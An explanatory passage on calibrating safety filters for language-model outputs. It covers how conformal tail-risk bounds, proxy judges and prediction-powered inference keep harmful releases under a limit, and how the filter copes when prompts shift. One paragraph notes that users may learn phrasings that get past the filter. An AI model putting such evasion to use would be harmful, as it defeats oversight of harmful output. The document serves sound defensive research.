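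This margin relies on a normal approximation, so the 95% confidence holds only in large samples. The approximation is least reliable when severe outputs are rare. If people rated every response in the sample 0, the estimate and its standard error would both be zero, and the evaluator would remove the filter.

Chen and colleagues also test two bounds that are valid for any sample size but much more cautious. The simpler one, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, in effect gives the worst 4.3% of prompts in a sample of 1,000 the highest possible rating. In the table, it would give an upper bound of 0.57 even at the strictest cut-off, so no cut-off shown would meet the limit of 0.30.

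### Why a poor score raises the cost and not the risk

The proof holds however poorly the judge's scores match human ratings. People rate the responses that each cut-off would release, so harmful responses that the judge scores low raise the measured risk, and the evaluator has to choose a stricter cut-off. A filter based on a poor score therefore withholds more responses, but it doesn't release more harm than the limit allows.

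In the worked example, a poor proxy score can force the filter to withhold far more outputs. Suppose again that harmful releases may make up at most 1% of all outputs. The judge's current cut-off meets this limit and withholds 8.3% of outputs. If the scores were random, 5% of the released outputs would be harmful at any cut-off, so the filter would have to withhold 80% of all outputs. If the judge gave its lowest scores to harmful outputs, the filter might have to withhold nearly everything.

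When a response scores below the cut-off, a system can generate another one instead of declining, but this takes more computation. If half of the responses to a prompt score below the cut-off, the system needs two attempts on average. A few difficult prompts can account for most of the attempts. For example, if every response passes for 99 of 100 prompts, but only 1% of responses pass for the remaining one, the system averages about two attempts per prompt.

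Chen and colleagues suggest generating responses until one passes, but the guarantee doesn't fully cover this. If none of a prompt's candidates passed during calibration, the prompt was counted as a refusal and given a rating of zero. A system that keeps trying will eventually answer that prompt, and people might rate the answer as harmful. To keep the guarantee, the system should try only as many candidates as in calibration and decline if none pass.

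Standard accuracy measures don't always show which score would let a system keep the most output at a given risk limit. Cheung and colleagues used AUROC to compare scores for detecting errors in reasoning steps. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong step gets a higher risk score than a random correct one. With the risk limit fixed at 5%, some scores with a higher AUROC let the system keep less of its reasoning. An evaluator choosing between judges should therefore compare how many outputs each would release at the required limit, using labels that aren't also used to set the final cut-off.

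### If the scorer has learned from the calibration labels

The judge's scores need not be accurate, but Chen and colleagues require the judge to be pre-trained and independent of the labelled data. As with a failure-rate estimate, fine-tuning the judge on those labels can hide errors it will still make on new outputs.

Suppose the evaluator in the table fine-tunes the judge until its scores match the human ratings of all the calibration responses, but its errors on new responses stay the same. Every calibration response that people rated 0.5 now scores 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 removes them all. The measured CVaR at that cut-off is 0.1 with no variation, so the reported upper bound is also 0.10, and the evaluator loosens the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.5. On new prompts, CVaR is about 0.48, which exceeds the limit of 0.30.

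Using the same labels to tune a score and set its cut-off does less harm when the tuning adjusts fewer parameters. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, using image classifiers that return a set of possible labels. They measured how much more often the sets missed the true label than intended. With 1,000 labelled images, this excess was negligible for most methods, which adjust only a few parameters. It was large for vector scaling, which adjusts many, and for a method that fine-tunes part of the model. On a larger dataset, increasing the number of labelled images from 6,000 to 10,000 roughly halved the excess for vector scaling.

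### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset for testing whether models produce toxic text. They generated 40 responses to each prompt with LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023, then removed low-quality and near-duplicate responses, leaving at most 32 per prompt. They used 60% of the prompts to set the cut-off and the rest to test it.

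The original Detoxify model stood in for the human raters, and the judges were three retrained copies of it. Their scores had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the original's, where 1 means that both models put all responses in the same order.

The researchers set CVaR limits from 0.15 to 0.35, at CVaR levels of 50%, 75% and 90%. CVaR on the test prompts stayed below the limit with all three judges and all three types of bound. The bound based on the normal approximation brought CVaR closest to the limit and needed the fewest attempts per prompt. Its advantage grew at higher CVaR levels, where the other two bounds were more conservative. The number of attempts also fell as the judge's correlation with the reference rose, which fits the argument that a poor proxy score increases the number of attempts without increasing risk.

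The experiment shows that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how the filter would perform with human ratings. Detoxify gives the same text the same score every time, while people disagree. The retrained copies may also miss the same harms as the original, such as coded insults. Human raters would count these insults as harm, which would require a stricter cut-off, so the filter could reject much more text than it did in the experiment.

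The same four researchers later extended the method to changing prompts in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They used a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, but again used Detoxify as the "human annotator" instead of human ratings.

Human ratings would have been expensive because the method needs one for every candidate, which could have meant up to 192,000 ratings for the 6,000 prompts used to set the cut-off. If the system always returned the candidate with the lowest score, people would need to rate only that candidate for each prompt, or 6,000 responses in total. The risk still couldn't fall as the cut-off loosened, so the same proof would apply. However, the system would have to generate all the candidates for every prompt and could no longer choose among those that pass.

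### When the prompts change

The guarantee covers only future prompts from the same population as the labelled ones. It also covers only the model that produced the rated responses, since a new model may write harmful text that the judge scores differently. The filter itself changes the prompts if users learn which phrasings get past it. Chen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labelled prompts that resemble the new ones, but leave this to future work.

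Their 2026 method no longer assumes a fixed population. After each prompt, the system receives the human rating of the worst response that passed, then tightens or loosens the cut-off. The method guarantees that the CVaR of the whole sequence of ratings approaches the limit over time, even if an adversary chooses the prompts.

In the experiment, the CVaR limit was 0.1 at the 85% level, and the researchers made the responses more toxic over time. The method kept CVaR close to the limit. For comparison, they used the 2025 method to set a fixed cut-off from the first 1,000 samples. With that cut-off, CVaR stayed well below the limit in every test, so the cut-off was stricter than necessary. These tests don't show a fixed cut-off becoming unsafe, although the theory allows it.

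The new guarantee is expensive to use with human raters because it needs a rating after every prompt. It also takes effect slowly. With the experiment's settings, the worst-case bound comes within 0.05 of the limit only after roughly 100,000 prompts, although the measured CVaR settled much sooner.

A cheaper option is to keep a fixed cut-off and check whether it still works. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) estimates a deployed model's current risk by applying PPI to a few human labels and many model-generated ones. An evaluator could use this estimate to decide when to collect new ratings and reset the cut-off.

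### Adding proxy labels to save human ones

The same combination of labels can also help set the cut-off. With few human labels, the upper bound on the error rate is far above the estimate, so the filter is stricter than it needs to be. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, narrow this gap with a large pool of proxy-labelled examples. They estimate the error rate at each cut-off with PPI and accept the cut-off only if an upper bound based on that estimate is below the limit.

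They tested three such bounds. One uses a normal approximation. The other two are valid for any sample size, one for any bounded measure of error and the other only for yes-or-no errors.

The first test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A classifier returned a set of possible labels for each photograph. These sets could miss the true label at most 15% of the time, and that limit had to hold with 90% confidence. The proxy label was the classifier's best guess, which was right about 81% of the time.

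With 130 human labels, the normal approximation gave a cut-off that broke the limit in 18 of 100 random splits of the data, instead of the intended 10. The other two bounds were valid. Of those two, the bound for yes-or-no errors did better with few labels because it was less cautious, and the general bound did better with a few thousand.

Einbinder and colleagues also treated all the proxy labels as true, but the resulting sets missed the true label too often. The same classifier had supplied both the scores and the proxy labels, so the sets contained the classifier's top prediction more often than the true label.

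In the second test, a language model classified film reviews as positive or negative and could stop reading once it was confident enough. The limit was on the accuracy lost by stopping early. With 300 human labels and 50,000 proxy labels, the bound for yes-or-no errors let the model stop earlier than human labels alone did at most of the points tested, while the general bound never let it stop early. With 4,000 human labels, the general bound did better than human labels alone, but the yes-or-no bound no longer did.

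These results may not carry over to a filter for rare harm. If the judge that filters the outputs also supplies the proxy labels, it will label every released output harmless, so those labels add no information about the harm that gets through. The evaluator needs either graded scores or a second judge.

Even a second judge may not help much. If it had the same sensitivity and specificity as the judge in the worked example, and the two made independent errors, it would flag about 410 of the released outputs in the pool of 10,000, only 45 of them correctly. The yes-or-no bound starts from the share of outputs that the proxy labels mark as harmful releases, so it would be above 4.1%, while the 1,000 human labels alone give an upper bound of about 1.05%. PPI++ with the best weight would do no worse than the human labels alone in large samples, but it would make each human label only about as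 informative as 1.1 labels used alone. The second judge would save many human labels only if its false-flag rate were well below the share of harmful releases that the evaluator is trying to measure.

For limits on CVaR, Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, extend PPI++ from averages to measures of the worst cases. Their estimate is

estimate = sample human CVaR + weight × (pool proxy CVaR − sample proxy CVaR).

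With the best weight, this estimate is at least as precise in large samples as one from the human ratings alone. An evaluator could use its upper bound in step 5 of conformal tail risk control. But CVaR at the 90% level depends mainly on the worst tenth of the ratings, and a sample of 200 human-rated prompts would include only about 20 of those. The large-sample formula might not be reliable with so few.
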